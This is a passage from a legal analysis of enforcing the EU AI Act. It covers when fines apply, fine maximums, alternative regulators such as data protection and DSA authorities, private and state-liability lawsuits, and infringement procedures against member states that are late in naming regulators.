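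The difference between orders and fines is greatest when the breach is already over. Suppose the firm that made the software sold it to the employer in June 2026 and has sold no more since. The firm's breach consisted of putting a banned system on the market, and it was complete before the country had penalties. The authority probably cannot fine the firm in 2027 for that sale, but it can order a recall, because the software is still running in the call centres. (A subscription is harder to classify. If the firm keeps hosting the software and renews the contract every month, the authority could argue that the firm is still supplying it.)

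If the employer had switched the software off itself on 31 December 2026, the regulator would have no ongoing monitoring to stop and probably could not impose a fine. Almost two years of illegal monitoring would then bring no penalty under the AI Act, although the employer might still face lawsuits or action by other regulators. Because governments publish the starting dates of their laws in advance, a well-advised company can work out when it needs to stop.

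### When the penalties came before the powers

Even in a country that adopted its penalty rules on time, the authority had to wait a year for most of its powers to investigate. It is unclear whether the authority can now fine a company for what the company did during that year.

Lawyers first disagreed about when fines could begin. The Commission's guidelines stated that the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would all "become applicable on 2 August 2025". Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), published a month after the draft guidelines, disputed this because the surveillance powers would start only in August 2026. The firm read the penalty chapter, which did start early, as only obliging governments to write penalty rules. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says the early date was meant to have everything ready by August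 2026. The firm concluded that fines before then were unlikely.

The Commission now dates enforcement from August 2026 too. But a first fine in November 2026, for example, could still cover conduct from November 2025, a possibility Simmons & Simmons do not discuss.

The general rule in EU law favours the authority. In Salumi, a 1981 customs case, the Court of Justice held that new procedural rules generally apply at once, even to open cases, while new rules of substance normally apply only to later events. A power to demand documents or test software is procedural. If the ban and the national fine both existed in November 2025, an authority that gained its investigative powers in August 2026 can probably use them to look into that month, and can then impose the fine.

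A company could cite the recital in reply. If the early date was only meant to give governments time to prepare, the legislator may have intended a full year without fines, similar to the one it gave developers of general-purpose models. The wording of each national law will also matter, because some may state which breaches they cover. Until the EU Court of Justice rules on this, companies in countries that met the deadline cannot safely assume that breaches during that year will go unpunished.

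### A breach that continues after the penalty law starts

The call-centre employer kept using the software after December 2026. From January to March 2027, the ban, the surveillance powers and the national penalty law were all in force. The authority can fine the employer for those months even if it opens the case after the employer has stopped using the software. Article 99 sets no time limit for bringing a case, so the limit depends on national law.

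The difficult part is the size of the fine. Article 99 lists the duration of the infringement as one factor, but has no rule for an infringement that began before the penalties took effect. The authority might want to treat the whole period as one breach lasting 26 months, while the employer would insist on three months. If the fine were strictly proportional to duration, the employer's figure would cut it to about a ninth.

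In Veeber v. Estonia (No. 2) (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 7 because the Estonian courts had convicted a man of a continuing tax offence partly for acts he committed before they became criminal. In Rohlena v. Czech Republic (2015), a man had abused his wife over several years, and a new offence of domestic abuse came into force partway through. The Czech courts applied the new offence to the whole period. The Court found no violation, mainly because the earlier assaults had already been crimes under older provisions.

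The employer's situation is closer to Veeber. Its conduct before 2027 was illegal, but no rule in its country set a penalty for it. An authority that wants its decision to survive an appeal should therefore base the fine on the three months alone.

The earlier period can still serve as evidence. Article 99 also requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, and an employer that had used banned software for almost two years would struggle to claim in 2027 that it had only just noticed. The line between using the past as evidence and punishing it is hard to draw. An authority would need to show in its reasoning that it was not punishing the employer for the earlier 23 months under the label of intent or negligence.

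The table divides the employer's 26 months by what was in force. The last column shows how the result would change in a country whose penalty rules had started on time.

| Period | In force | Order to stop under the Act | Fine in the employer's country | Fine in a country with penalty rules since 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 1 August 2025 (6 months) | The ban | No | No | No |
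| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 (12 months) | The ban and the Act's penalty chapter | No | Probably not | Disputed. Probably yes, in a decision after 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August to 31 December 2026 (5 months) | The above and the surveillance powers | Yes, if the country has an authority with the necessary powers | Probably not | Yes |
| 1 January to 31 March 2027 (3 months) | The above and the national penalty law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

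The first row is the same in both countries because the Act's penalty chapter did not yet apply. In the second and third rows, the government that was late has probably given the employer up to 17 months without the risk of a fine.

### How large the fine could be

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. Seven per cent of the employer's €200 million turnover is €14 million, so its maximum fine is €35 million, or 17.5% of its turnover. The percentage is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

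The maximum fine is €35 million whether the illegal use lasted three months or 26, so the dispute over the earlier period affects only how close to that maximum the authority can set the fine.

For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is instead the lower of the two figures. The EU defines an SME as a business with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A call-centre company with a turnover of €200 million would almost certainly have too many staff to qualify, but if it did, its maximum would be €14 million.

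The 2026 amendments created a category, small mid-caps, for companies that have outgrown the SME limits. These firms have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. To soften the jump in obligations that a growing firm faces, the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave small mid-caps the lower maximum fine for most breaches, but not for banned practices. The table shows the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €200 million in each category.

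| Breach | Larger company | Small mid-cap | SME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice (€35 million or 7%) | €35 million | €35 million | €14 million |
| Most other breaches (€15 million or 3%) | €15 million | €6 million | €6 million |
| Misleading information to an authority (€7.5 million or 1%) | €7.5 million | €2 million | €2 million |

The figures could be higher if the employer belongs to a larger group. Article 99 refers to the turnover of the "undertaking", and in EU competition law that word can cover a parent company and its subsidiaries together. If courts read the AI Act the same way, and the group's turnover is €2 billion, the maximum rises to €140 million.

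Any fine would probably be much lower than these amounts. It has to be proportionate, and *Chapter XII* lists many factors that could reduce it, including the number of people affected and the harm to them, how far the employer cooperated, whether it reported the breach itself, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. Money the employer gained or saved through the breach could increase the fine. If the software let it employ fewer supervisors, for example, the authority could take those savings into account, though it would again have to be careful about savings made before 2027.

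All these maximums are for a private employer. Each member state decides whether and how much authorities can fine its public bodies, so a city council that used the same software in its own call centre might face no fine.

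## Who can act when the AI regulator is missing

The AI Act's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of the people in them, took effect on 2 December 2026. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium expects to give its telecoms regulator the central role and has reserved money for it, but the Belgian parliament still has to vote on the bill, and nobody has set a date.

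Suppose a man in Antwerp uses a small nudification app on photographs of a colleague and shares the results. The police can investigate him, but only a market surveillance authority can use the AI Act to take the app off the Belgian market, and Belgium doesn't have one. His colleague can still try regulators with older powers, authorities in other countries, and the courts.

### What a complaint can achieve

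Under Article 85 of the AI Act, people and companies can complain to a market surveillance authority even if they have suffered no harm and are based in another country. If the app is also available in Germany, the woman in Antwerp can write to the Bundesnetzagentur's complaints desk.

The right to complain under the AI Act is weak even where an authority exists. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work, but it has no deadline and need not send the complainant a decision. By contrast, the GDPR lets complainants take a data protection authority to court if they hear nothing from it for three months. Under the AI Act, anyone who wants to challenge an authority that doesn't respond has to rely on national administrative law.

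### Data protection authorities

Every member state has a data protection authority, and a nudification app has to process photographs of identifiable people. In Luxembourg, the data protection authority is also the planned AI regulator. But Sadia Berdaï, who heads its AI unit, said in June 2026 that "we are not competent to enforce the AI Act" until parliament passed the national law, as Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. In the meantime, the same staff could use the GDPR to open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint, order a company to stop processing data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

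Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used these powers against several chatbot providers. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, although it had no AI mandate. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures. OpenAI made concessions, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

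The Garante's fine was less successful. On 2 November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other breaches, it found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

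The judge found that the Garante had lost the right to decide the case, so she did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened penalty proceedings. The Garante sent Ireland its files on the continuing breaches and kept the files on breaches it considered complete. The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

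The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to examine the substance of the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that just after the judgment, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. Digital Policy Alert listed no appeal as of late November, which does not rule one out.

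After this judgment, a national data protection authority is a good substitute for a missing AI regulator mainly against companies with no EU establishment. It can also act in purely local cases and take urgent temporary measures. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company behind Clothoff, a nudification app run from the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *AI*. The Garante had found gaps in the information for users and in the protection of minors. The company had also been late in appointing an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies without an EU establishment, so the objection that defeated the OpenAI fine probably does not apply to this one.

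The Belgian data protection authority could likewise order the app's operator to stop. An operator with no staff or money in the EU might ignore the order, but a Belgian AI regulator would have the same problem.

For other banned systems, the GDPR can be harder to use than the AI Act. If an employer runs software that reads call-centre workers' emotions, an AI regulator only has to show what the software does and that no medical or safety exception applies. A data protection authority has to show that the processing was unlawful, and the employer can argue over its legal basis, interests and safeguards.

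### Grok and the Digital Services Act

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. These requests produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The AI Act did not specifically ban such tools at the time. The EU treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026).

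The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. Only the Commission can enforce this duty. It can impose interim measures, accept binding commitments and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

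The Commission has to show that X failed to assess or reduce the risk, not that each image was illegal. The evidence looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X could reply that Grok is a separate service outside the scope of its reports, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess.

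In early December, more than ten months after the investigation began, the Commission had not reached a decision. xAI had announced technical restrictions in January, but dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's own website in June, according to a Wired investigation that Clubic summarised in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Public pressure seems to have led to some changes quickly, but the legal procedure has not yet resulted in a penalty.

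Other authorities took up the case. Ireland's data protection authority, which is X's lead privacy regulator in the EU because the company's European base is in Dublin, opened a GDPR inquiry in February. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, accusing them of harming consumers (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Private plaintiffs have also sued, some alleging that Grok made nude images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026).

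Since 2 December, the AI Office can also pursue Grok under the new ban, without waiting for national authorities in Belgium, Austria or Croatia, because xAI develops both the chatbot and its underlying model. The missing authorities matter much more for small apps built on another company's model, which the strictest DSA duties do not cover either. When more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to clarify the law on nudification, they warned that enforcement against large platforms alone would leave similar tools running elsewhere (Digital Watch, *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps*).

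### Consumer, sector and fundamental-rights bodies

Consumer authorities can act when a company misleads its customers. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case against the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings. The same approach might work against a chatbot that poses as a human to sell something. It would not help the woman in Antwerp, because the app's paying customers got what they expected.

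Sector regulators can use their existing powers too. A financial supervisor can examine how a bank's software scores borrowers, and a labour inspectorate can look into how a call centre monitors its workers. But they have to find a breach of banking or labour law, because they cannot apply the AI Act until their country gives them that role.

Even the three countries that the 81 parliamentarians singled out have named their fundamental-rights bodies under Article 77 of the Act: 19 in Austria, 20 in Belgium and seven in Croatia, according to the Future of Life Institute. These bodies can demand a company's documents only if they need them for their own work. For example, an equality body could demand a hiring tool's test results if it needed them for a discrimination case.

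Fundamental-rights bodies can request little at present, because most of the documentation duties concern high-risk systems and do not begin until December 2027. If the documents then prove insufficient, a body can ask for a technical test of the system, but a market surveillance authority has to organise it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that requests for documents should also go through that authority. If the adopted amendments follow that proposal, much of Article 77 will be unusable in a country without a market surveillance authority. Article 77 does not let fundamental-rights bodies fine a company or take its system off the market.

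### Authorities in other countries

An authority elsewhere in the EU may be able to stop the app's maker. In June, Berdaï named Italy and Denmark among the few countries whose laws already allowed them to enforce the nudification ban (Soares). Germany's law has since come into force.

If one of these authorities has good reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond its own country. The company must then fix or withdraw the system everywhere in the EU it has supplied.

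If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system from its own national market and notify the authorities in the other countries. Those authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities have to take similar measures without undue delay. If anyone objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months, or within 60 days for a banned practice.

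So a German order against the app could help people in Belgium if the company obeys it. If the company ignores the order, the procedure relies on each country's authority to impose the restriction locally, and Belgium has nobody to do that. The company could in theory lose the German market and keep offering the app in Belgium.

The procedure also works only when a system is supplied in more than one country. If a Belgian call-centre company developed its own emotion-recognition software and used it only in Belgium, no foreign authority would have a reason to act. If the company instead bought the software from a firm that also sells in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur could pursue the seller but could not inspect the Belgian call centre.

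An authority that spends months on a case that mainly benefits another country's residents is spending its own taxpayers' money on them. With the staffing that most countries plan, it will probably put domestic complaints first.

### Lawsuits against the company

In the late 1980s, a British importer began selling table grapes under names such as "White Seedless" and "Coryn". Muñoz, a Spanish grower, believed the grapes were the variety it sold as "Superior Seedless" and that the labels therefore broke an EU regulation on quality standards. It complained several times to the responsible British inspectorate, which did nothing. In 1998 Muñoz sued the importer. The High Court agreed the labels were illegal, but dismissed the case because it thought growers had no right to sue over the regulation.

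The EU's Court of Justice (2002) disagreed, ruling that a trader must be able to enforce these standards against a competitor in a civil court. It reasoned that such lawsuits supplement the authorities' work and discourage breaches that are often hard to detect.

The ruling should help a call-centre company that loses contracts to a rival using banned software. The ban is clear enough for a court to apply, and the lack of a regulator justifies a lawsuit at least as well as a regulator's failure to act. But the grape standards expressly aimed to ensure fair competition, so judges might be less willing to find a right to sue in parts of the AI Act that protect people's privacy or dignity. A worker, however, could argue that the ban on emotion recognition exists to protect workers, and that they therefore have a better claim to enforce it than any competitor.

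Muñoz wanted an order to stop the sales. *Courage v Crehan*, a dispute between a brewery and a pub tenant, is the more useful precedent for damages. In 2001 the Court held that someone could claim damages for a breach of EU competition law even if they were a party to the illegal contract, unless they bore significant responsibility for the breach (Fernández and Moreno-Tapia, 2007). No EU judgment has yet extended this right to breaches of the AI Act.

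Several other laws allow claims without relying on these precedents.

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition, for example under German law | Competitors and certain associations | Breach of a rule that governs conduct on the market | An order to stop; damages for competitors if the company was at fault |
| Collective action under an EU directive | Approved consumer organisations and public bodies | A breach that harms or may harm consumers as a group | An order to stop; compensation where other law provides for it |
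| Product liability under the new EU directive | Any injured person | A defect, damage and a causal link | Compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data |
| Damages under the GDPR | Anyone harmed by unlawful processing of personal data | A breach, damage and a causal link | Compensation, including for distress |

Unfair-competition law is probably the fastest of these in Germany, where companies routinely send each other warning letters and can get injunctions within weeks. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice allowed a German pharmacist to use this law against a rival over a breach of the GDPR, so the AI Act probably does not rule out such claims either. German courts would still have to decide which of the Act's duties govern conduct on the market. The duty to label deepfakes very likely does, since it affects what customers see.

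Collective actions became available when Article 110 added the AI Act to the list of consumer laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive. An approved organisation can seek an order to stop a violation without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also sue in another member state, so a Dutch organisation could bring a case in Austria. But the directive protects consumers, which excludes employees whose employer monitors them at work. Organisations also need money for a case that may last for years.

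Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies only to products that go on the market after that date. If the woman in Antwerp developed a diagnosed depression, she might be able to claim compensation from the maker of a newly launched app, even if she was not its customer. The directive presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm she suffered, and she could argue that the nudification ban is such a rule. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence. Someone who lost only a job offer or a loan could not use the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

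A worker whose employer uses AI to read their emotions has one most realistic option, which is to claim damages under the GDPR. The worker must prove that they actually suffered distress, but the EU Court of Justice does not require it to be serious. Awards for distress alone are often small, so few people will sue their current employer to get one.

All these claimants have to prove a breach without an inspector's powers. In the grape case, experts examined the fruit and the importer conceded its variety, but a competitor cannot examine software that runs inside another company's call centre. The victim of a nudification app has the image, but she may have to show that it depicts her and that she did not agree to it. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), allows such images only with consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".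 The researcher Silvia Semenzin told Soares that the person who made or shared the image should have to prove consent.

### Suing the state

A victim could also sue the government for damage caused by its delay. This kind of claim goes back to *Francovich*, a 1991 case about Italian workers whose employers had gone bankrupt without paying them. An EU directive required a fund to cover such wages, but Italy had not set one up. The EU Court of Justice held that a state can owe people compensation when it breaks EU law.

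Under the test the Court later developed, the rule the state broke must give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the damage. Seriousness should be the easiest condition to meet here, because Article 70 set a clear deadline for naming authorities, and a country that missed it by more than a year would have few excuses.

The condition about rights is harder to meet. In *Peter Paul* (2004), savers had lost money in the collapse of a German bank and blamed poor supervision. The Court held that the EU's banking directives did not give savers a right to have the authorities supervise the bank properly. In 2022 it also rejected compensation claims based on the EU's air-quality directives. A court could easily conclude that the AI Act's duty to name an authority serves the public in general, although a claimant could point out that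 the Act expressly aims to protect fundamental rights and lets individuals complain to the authority.

Most of the remaining claims would probably fail on causation. If the man in Antwerp made his images on 10 December 2026, the ban had been in force for eight days, and even an excellent regulator would be unlikely to have removed the app by then. A claimant relying on the older bans would have to leave out everything before August 2026, when authorities throughout the EU first received their main powers. They would then have to show that a regulator would have learned of the system, chosen to investigate it and stopped it before the harm occurred. Regulators have wide discretion over which cases to take, so a judge would have to guess at each step.

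A claim would be much stronger if several victims had reported the same app to the Belgian government, authorities elsewhere had ordered it off the market, and it had stayed available in Belgium for another year. The claimant could then compare Belgium with countries where the app had disappeared. But the app's maker and the man who used it would still have caused her harm more directly.

A company harmed by the delay would face similar problems. If it cannot get a medical device certified because its country has no notifying authority, and therefore no notified bodies for AI, it can usually go to a notified body in another member state. A court would expect it to try that before seeking compensation from the government for lost sales.

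### Breaches with no identifiable victim

From December 2027, the makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design their systems to record events. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool skips all of this. The tool may still treat every applicant fairly, or it may reject older women slightly too often. An applicant sees only the rejection. She cannot prove that the missing documentation caused her a loss, and she will struggle to show discrimination without the test results it should contain.

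Her alternatives are poor. The tool has not injured her, so product liability does not apply. A data protection authority can examine how the tool used her data, but it cannot enforce the AI Act's rules on testing and risk management. A rival developer would like to see a competitor penalized for skimping on compliance, but it cannot see the competitor's internal files, and a court may decide that internal paperwork is unrelated to market conduct. An equality body could ask for the documents if it had reason to suspect this particular tool, but it may never have one.

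Some duties without an obvious victim are easier for outsiders to check than others. Since 2 December, nearly all AI image generators have had to mark their output in a form that software can detect. A competitor or a consumer organisation can generate some images, test them for the marks and go to court with the results. Outsiders can't test in this way whether the developer of a hiring tool assessed its risks before selling it, but a market surveillance authority can ask the developer for its file without waiting for a complaint.

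## How the EU forces governments to appoint regulators

Belgium, Austria and the other countries without a market surveillance authority are breaking EU law, because the AI Act required them to name one by 2 August 2025. The European Commission can take them to the EU Court of Justice through the infringement procedure, which can end in a fine of many millions of euros. But when a government is late in carrying out a regulation such as the AI Act, the Commission normally has to win in court twice before the government pays anything.

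### From the first letter to the fine

The first round follows Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission sends the government a letter of formal notice, which describes the suspected breach and usually gives it two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, a formal statement that the country is breaking EU law, usually with another two months to comply. It can then refer the case to the Court. If the Court finds that the country has broken EU law, the country must comply, but this first judgment normally carries no fine.

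If the government still does nothing, the Commission can start a second round under Article 260(2). It sends another letter of formal notice, skips the reasoned opinion, and goes back to the Court with a proposed fine. The Court sets the final amount. It can order a lump sum for past delay, a penalty for each further day, or both.

The Commission has no deadlines of its own, so the time between steps varies widely. In the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2025), Finland received a reasoned opinion more than five years after its first letter, and Croatia received one after almost seven years. Spain's case moved faster, according to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026). Spain missed a July 2025 deadline for a report on nature conservation, and the Commission sent a letter in January 2026 and a reasoned opinion that July. A government's failure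 to name an authority is about as easy to prove as a missing report, so cases over the AI Act should be among the faster ones.

The second round can be slow too. The Court ruled against Poland over its forest management plans in March 2023, but the Commission did not send the follow-up letter until January 2026, as Agence Europe's *Poland ordered to comply with Court of Justice judgment* (2026) reports. Governments can also comply only in part. After losing a case over 61 nature sites, Portugal formally designated all of them as conservation zones, but the Commission found that they still had no conservation objectives or measures and decided to go back to the Court, according to The Portugal News (2024). A government that lost a case over the AI Act could similarly name an authority and leave it without legal powers.

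Most governments comply before they can be fined. The Commission closed 48 cases in July 2026 and another 55 in November because the countries had fixed the problem. A letter from the Commission can also help the ministry responsible, which may have been trying for months to get its bill onto the parliamentary timetable.

The Court ruled in *Star Fruit* (1989) that the Commission is free to decide whether to open a case against a member state. A victim of a nudification app in Antwerp could therefore complain to the Commission about Belgium but could not force the Commission to sue. Another member state could bring its own case under Article 259, but governments very rarely sue each other.

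### Why a late directive costs more than a late regulation

Article 260(3) allows the Court to impose a fine in its first judgment for one kind of breach, a government's failure to notify the Commission of the measures that write a directive into national law. The EU's governments added this power in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, because governments were often late in writing directives into law and two court cases took too long.

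The shortcut does not apply to the AI Act because the Act is a regulation. The Act still needs national law for powers and penalties, and drafting that law is much the same work as writing a directive into national law. A government that is late with bills for both a directive and the AI Act therefore has a financial reason to finish the directive's bill first.

While a case is pending, the Commission can also ask the Court for interim measures backed by daily payments. In 2021 the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the disciplining of judges. The Commission would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. That would be difficult to prove in a case about a missing AI regulator, especially if the Commission had waited more than a year before complaining.

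### How the Commission calculates a fine

The Commission set out its current method in January 2023. For the daily penalty, it multiplies four numbers:

- a basic amount, €3,000 a day in 2023
- a coefficient for seriousness, from 1 to 20
- a coefficient for duration, from 1 to 3, which rises by 0.1 for each month
- a factor for the country's ability to pay, based mainly on the size of its economy

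To calculate the lump sum, the Commission multiplies a basic amount of €1,000 for each day of the breach by the coefficient for seriousness and the country factor. Each country also has a minimum lump sum. The Commission updates its figures every year, so a new case would use somewhat different ones.

Poland's case over the Whistleblower Directive shows how this works. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law at work, and governments had to write it into national law by 17 December 2021. When the Commission sued Poland in 2023, it used 10 for seriousness, 1.3 for duration and 1.37 for Poland's ability to pay:

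- Daily penalty: €3,000 × 10 × 1.3 × 1.37 = €53,430
- Lump sum for each day of delay: €1,000 × 10 × 1.37 = €13,700

In April 2024 the Court ordered Poland to pay a lump sum of €7 million plus €40,000 a day. The Court objected that the Commission had automatically used the same coefficient for seriousness for every country that was late with a directive.

If Poland lost a first case over its AI authority and ignored the judgment for 20 months before the Commission decided to go back to the Court, the same figures for seriousness and ability to pay would give a daily penalty of €3,000 × 10 × 2 × 1.37 = €82,200, or about €30 million a year. That is more than twice what Germany expects to spend each year on staff and running costs for AI supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur, so a government would not save money by paying such a fine instead of funding a regulator.

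But in a second case, the Commission counts the delay from the first judgment, so earlier years of delay add nothing to the fine. Under Article 260(3), by contrast, it counts from the original deadline. Germany's whistleblower law came into force in July 2023, a few months after the Commission sued, but in March 2025 the Court still ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the earlier delay.

### The Digital Services Act coordinators

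The closest precedent for the missing AI authorities is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the online platform law behind the Commission's Grok investigation. Like the AI Act, it is a regulation that relies partly on national regulators. Each government had to name a digital services coordinator by 17 February 2024, give it powers to investigate and enforce, and set penalties.

The Commission reacted quickly, opening cases on 24 April 2024 against the six countries named in *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia* (European Commission, 2024). It sent Spain a letter in July. It then sent reasoned opinions to Czechia, Cyprus and Portugal in October (Agence Europe, *Three EU countries have still not empowered their national DSA coordinators*, 2024) and to Spain in December. On 7 May 2025 it decided to take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court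 (Kroet, *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*, 2025). Estonia and Slovakia, both in the first group, were no longer on the list, presumably because they had done enough by then.

Of the five countries, only Poland had named no coordinator to enforce the DSA, according to *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement. The other four had each named one but had not given it the necessary powers. Cyprus, for instance, had chosen its broadcasting regulator (Cyprus News Agency's *Cyprus referred to EU court for not empowering its Digital Services Coordinator*). None of the five had set out penalties.

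The Commission considered both situations breaches serious enough to take to court. If it does the same under the AI Act, it could sue even a government that has named an authority but passed no law giving that authority powers.

The Commission can also take months to file a case after deciding to sue. After the announcement in May 2025, the Czech industry ministry said that the Commission had not yet filed its case and that the country faced no fines for now (European Newsroom's *Brussels sues five EU countries including the Czech Republic*). The Commission filed its case against Spain on 17 December 2025, more than seven months after the decision. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026), the published notice of the case, records that the Spanish authorities do not dispute their failure. Even so, the Commission asks only for a declaration that Spain was in breach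 on 16 February 2025, when the deadline in its reasoned opinion ran out, and for Spain to pay the costs of the case. Spain can face financial penalties only if it stays in breach after losing (The Diplomat in Spain, 2025).

The Commission's case against Portugal also asks only for a declaration and costs, MLex reported in March (*Portugal faces EU action over missed Digital Services Act implementing deadline*, 2026). On 15 April, Portugal adopted a law that made its communications regulator the coordinator and gave some of the work to two other bodies (European Audiovisual Observatory). The Court can still rule against Portugal, because it judges the situation as it stood when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expired, but Portugal now has a good chance of avoiding a second case.

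Poland took longest. In May 2025 its government said its bill was at an advanced stage, according to Polskie Radio (2025). Parliament passed a bill, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026 because it would also have let officials order the removal of online content, which he called "administrative censorship" (Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026)). The Commission still urged Poland to adopt the rules (Polskie Radio's *EU urges Poland to adopt Digital Services Act* (2026)).

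The government then split the bill in two. In September the president signed the first part, which makes the head of the telecoms regulator the coordinator and allows fines on platforms, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026). It took effect on 6 November, almost 33 months after the deadline. A week later he vetoed the second part, which covered blocking illegal content, because parliament had widened officials' powers late in the process (InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026)). Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień* describes Poland as the only EU country whose coordinator cannot block such content.

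The first Polish law may still satisfy the Commission, because the DSA mostly lets each country decide in its own law who can order the removal of a particular post. If it does not, Poland will not be able to use the veto as a defence, because under the Court's case law a country is responsible for all its institutions, including a president who disagrees with the government. But a Court ruling against Poland would have given Nawrocki little reason to sign a bill he regarded as censorship. He signed after the government had removed the part he objected to.

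The DSA cases may well have led Portugal and Poland to give their bills higher priority. Portugal's law came 11 months after the Commission decided to sue, and Poland's took effect after 18 months. But neither government had paid a fine by then, and Poland's timing seems to have depended more on the domestic dispute than on the Court.

### How quickly the Commission acted over other laws

When governments miss the deadline for adopting a directive into national law, the Commission almost always sends them a letter quickly. For example, governments had until 10 January 2026 to adopt rules on a shared database of company information, and on 27 March the Commission sent letters to those that had not (Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against Member States* (2026)). In September it sent more letters over directives on subjects such as energy and human trafficking,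 and nearly every member state received at least one (The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026)).

The Commission's speed has varied far more with regulations. The Data Governance Act, a regulation on data sharing, required governments to name authorities by 24 September 2023, and the Commission waited eight months before sending letters. It waited almost three years over the Deforestation Regulation, which is meant to keep products linked to deforestation off the EU market. The deadline was 30 December 2023, and on 19 November 2026 the Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not fully naming or notifying their authorities (EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026)).

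| Law | Deadline for governments | First letters | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive | 17 December 2021 | January 2022, to 24 countries | 6 weeks | Fines for Poland in April 2024 and for five other countries in March 2025 |
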